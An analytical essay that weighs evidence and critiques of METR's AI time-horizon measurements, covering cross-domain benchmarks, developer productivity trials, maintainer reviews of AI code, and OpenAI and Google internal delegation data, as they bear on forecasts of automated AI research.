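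In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four reasonable growth curves fit the version 1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts over longer periods.

### Other kinds of work, and another definition

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were doubling every two to six months, and about every three months for one set of contest problems. Horizons for computer use were growing at a similar rate but were much shorter, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling roughly every 20 months. METR saw no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

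The data behind these rates are weaker than METR's data on its own software tasks. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts. For the contest problems, Kwa, a former contestant, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Where METR had only an overall score, it used the slope of the success curve from its software tasks. In some domains, the idea of a horizon did not apply. One Google model correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so length barely predicted difficulty.

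Witkin, in a comment on Transformer, argues that the comparison does not independently support the trend, because these benchmarks share the weaknesses of METR's and AI companies train hard for all of them. This is a fair objection to treating nine similar curves as nine confirmations, but it does not explain the slow case, which matters most for forecasts about the whole economy. A horizon that doubles every 20 months takes more than ten years to grow 75-fold, compared with less than two years if it doubles every 3.6 months.

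The growth rate also depends on how one defines a horizon. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon by the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Like the horizon in the toy model above, it is a crossing point, so it can grow very quickly even while the model improves steadily.

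### Does capability have a scale?

Lewis's more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say how fast it is growing. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but points on a test don't measure ability in equal steps. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

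Two hours is twice one hour, but Lewis argues that a doubled horizon need not mean doubled capability, because the time people need probably grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, steady improvement in AI will produce exponential growth in horizons, and the curve is steep because people take so much longer on hard problems. In METR's data, each extra six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. It would also be odd to treat the horizon itself as capability, because the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would then count as a bigger advance than everything in AI before it.

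Nguyen and Fithian's result fits this view. They estimated an ability score for each model, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The same data can therefore look like steady growth in ability or exponential growth in horizon.

Forecasters can defend measuring tasks in human time without claiming that capability is growing exponentially. Whether AI will complete month-long software tasks in 2027 is a question about hours, and the answer doesn't depend on any scale of capability. Lewis's argument is strongest against the next step, which is using time horizons to predict the automation of research. A doubling of the horizon has no fixed value for that prediction, so forecasters need separate evidence of how much more work AI can take over with each doubling.

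## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

Evidence on whether test success carries over has to come from real work, which critics expect to be much harder for AI than METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks. An engineer at a company often has to find out what a colleague wants, follow unwritten conventions and avoid mistakes that no test would catch.

Witkin, writing in Transformer, takes this argument from METR's own paper, which lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form of the answer and leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a single mistake. The task environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

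Witkin also suspects that models have memorized some answers, because about a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main source of tasks, have public solutions. That suspicion looks weak for recent models. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop when the public tasks were removed came from RE-Bench, and a model that had memorized HCAST answers should have dropped on HCAST too.

The critics' other main objection is reliability, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. One reply is that a 50% success rate is still useful when failures are easy to spot, because the user can run the model again. But failures often recur on the same tasks. If they were independent, four attempts at each task with a 50% success rate would leave only 6% of the tasks unsolved. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

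The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Requiring a high success rate still delays automation. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the 98% horizon is about 6.5 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so at the recent growth rate it reaches any given length about two years later.

### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of their tasks affects models' performance. They defined 16 "messiness factors", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and scored every task of a minute or longer by how many applied to it. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Witkin points out that no model in the analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its headline result.

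However, success on the messier half had improved about as fast as success on the cleaner half, and Kwa and colleagues found no plateau. If messiness only divides every horizon by a constant factor, it pushes back the forecast date without changing the doubling time. Dividing by eight, for example, adds a delay of three doublings, or 11 months at the recent rate.

The analysis can't show whether the factor stays constant for real jobs, because even METR's messier tasks are fairly clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The same problem weakens Witkin's use of the result, which treats the messier half of the tasks as a stand-in for real software work.

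### Years-long tasks that AI can check for itself

METR's horizons may be far too short for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that as of March 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, or about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had previously expected it to be four times as long.

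Easy checking helps because the AI can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them. A bad decision along the way does little harm, because the next round of tests exposes it. Easy checking also helps earlier, when the AI is trained with reinforcement learning.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives similar evidence from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents could complete tasks that would take people weeks.

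The AI did much worse on a hard AI research task, where Greenblatt estimated that it made a few days to a little over a week of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thinks AIs' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He also puts the 90% horizon on easily checked software at only hours or days.

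Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Most AI research today isn't easy to check, because it needs expensive experiments or good judgment, but he expects some speed-up from the parts that are easy to check. His results make a single time horizon for "software" hard to defend, because the horizon can be several hundred hours or a few hours at the same date, depending on how easily the AI can check its work.

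### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

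Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The slowdown shows that a model can have a horizon of nearly an hour on test tasks without helping experts on code they know well. It doesn't measure how useful a 2026 model is. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant to later models, because people still estimate their own speed-ups. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it took 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in the April survey, their actual uplift would be about 2.7x rather than the 4x they reported. This matters for forecasts that use self-reported uplift, though nobody knows whether the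 error is still that large.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

METR nevertheless concluded that recent models speed developers up, and that the raw figures probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done.

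These selection effects will grow as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that the 2025 slowdown had ended than of how much AI sped up work, even for the models available at the time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids part of the problem by giving every participant an AI model, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

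This is a large gain between two models from the same year. But the task has an easily measured goal, so it resembles METR's test tasks more than the open-source work did. The result also can't be compared directly with the 1.04x and 1.2x from February, because nobody worked without AI.

### Passing the tests and merging the code

Automatic scoring can also credit models with work that a project would not accept. METR first examined this in August 2025, with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects without changes. The code often did its main job but lacked documentation, adequate tests or proper formatting.

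A larger comparison followed in March 2026. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes were meant to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real repairs to open-source software. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the reasons included poor code quality and broken conventions.

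Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR adjusted the AI results accordingly. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their code after a reviewer's comments. The comparison shows that passing tests overstated how much finished work those models could deliver, but some of the rejected code may have needed only minor fixes.

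### Inside OpenAI and Google

By late 2026, AI companies had data on the tasks their researchers delegate to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

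Agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from OpenAI's September data that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The success rate would therefore be lower if only unaided work counted.

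Naam argues that these data and similar figures from Google refute the forecasts built on METR's chart. He finds that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Each ratio divides a horizon estimated from benchmarks by one estimated from work inside the company. Naam gets the benchmark horizon by converting the model's ECI score, which combines many benchmarks, into the METR horizon expected of a model with that score. The internal horizon is the task length at which the company's agents would succeed 80% of the time. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and therefore benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

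OpenAI's success rates for the two task lengths allow a rough check. Placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October, close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for the remaining tasks if one delegated task in five is impossible.

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
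|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks are possible | 51 min to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| One in five is impossible | 1.2 to 4.1 hours | 4 months | 19 to 44 min | 6 months |

One objection from Naam's critics is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may give an agent a vague request or an experiment that cannot work, whereas METR removes faulty tasks from its collection. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 80% success at any task length. A share of one in five is only an illustration, but it nearly triples the 80% horizon in October and would reduce Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 12.

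It has an even larger effect on Naam's other claim, that horizons inside OpenAI are growing far more slowly than the forecasts predict. The slow growth appears mainly at 80% success, where it depends on estimating the horizon from much longer tasks. At 50%, or if some tasks are impossible, internal horizons double every four to six months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tests. The changing task mix makes all of these rates uncertain.

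The ECI conversion is a smaller problem for the ratio of 33. METR directly measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which gives roughly five to seven hours. Naam's converted figures fall in or near that range. But he also gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1, which he calls 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That is about as long as METR's 50% horizon, so it is probably several times too long to compare with an 80% horizon, and the ratio of 133 deserves much less weight than the ratio of 33.

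Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and METR's assessment found faster progress at Anthropic. Such a lead would matter for forecasts because the most advanced company would probably automate its research first. But it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam compares each company's internal results with its own model's benchmark performance. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and Naam reasonably objects to forecasts that rely on the company's redacted evidence.

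A more important difference may be whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, while the natural comparison at OpenAI is a researcher who already knows the project. If OpenAI's researchers have the same 5- to 18-fold advantage that METR's engineers had on their own code, a job that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors a day or more. That could account for much of the gap at 50% success, where METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the internal figure of 2.2 hours.

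In March, Greenblatt estimated the gap between METR's tasks and random internal tasks at only a factor of two or three. OpenAI's figures suggest a larger gap, even after generous allowances, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. So Naam is right that nobody should read a 27-hour METR horizon as 27 hours of an AI researcher's work. But a constant factor of 12 would delay a forecast by only about 13 months at METR's recent rate. To rule out early dates, Naam would have to show that time horizons on internal tasks are growing much more slowly than on METR's, and the data are too weak to establish that.

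### METR's tests of judgment

AI research also includes decisions that nobody can score automatically, such as which question to study next. The June progress report found agents much weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment or an understanding of opponents. In November 2026, METR added tests of judgment to its measurements. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

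Press accounts emphasized the failures. Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. It also said that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both judgments of the evaluations could be right, because an evaluation could meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to METR.

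The headline that models "lag on judgment" is fair as a comparison with coding, but it leaves out the improvement over the year, which METR emphasizes. The title of the paper by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", and they report progress on tasks that are hard to score as well as on checkable ones.

Forecasters cannot yet extrapolate from that improvement, because two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. The step from "borderline" to the judgment of a leading researcher could also be short or long. Matt Putz, one of the report's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The AI Futures Project therefore has no equivalent of METR's chart for testing its estimates of research taste, on which its dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher depend.
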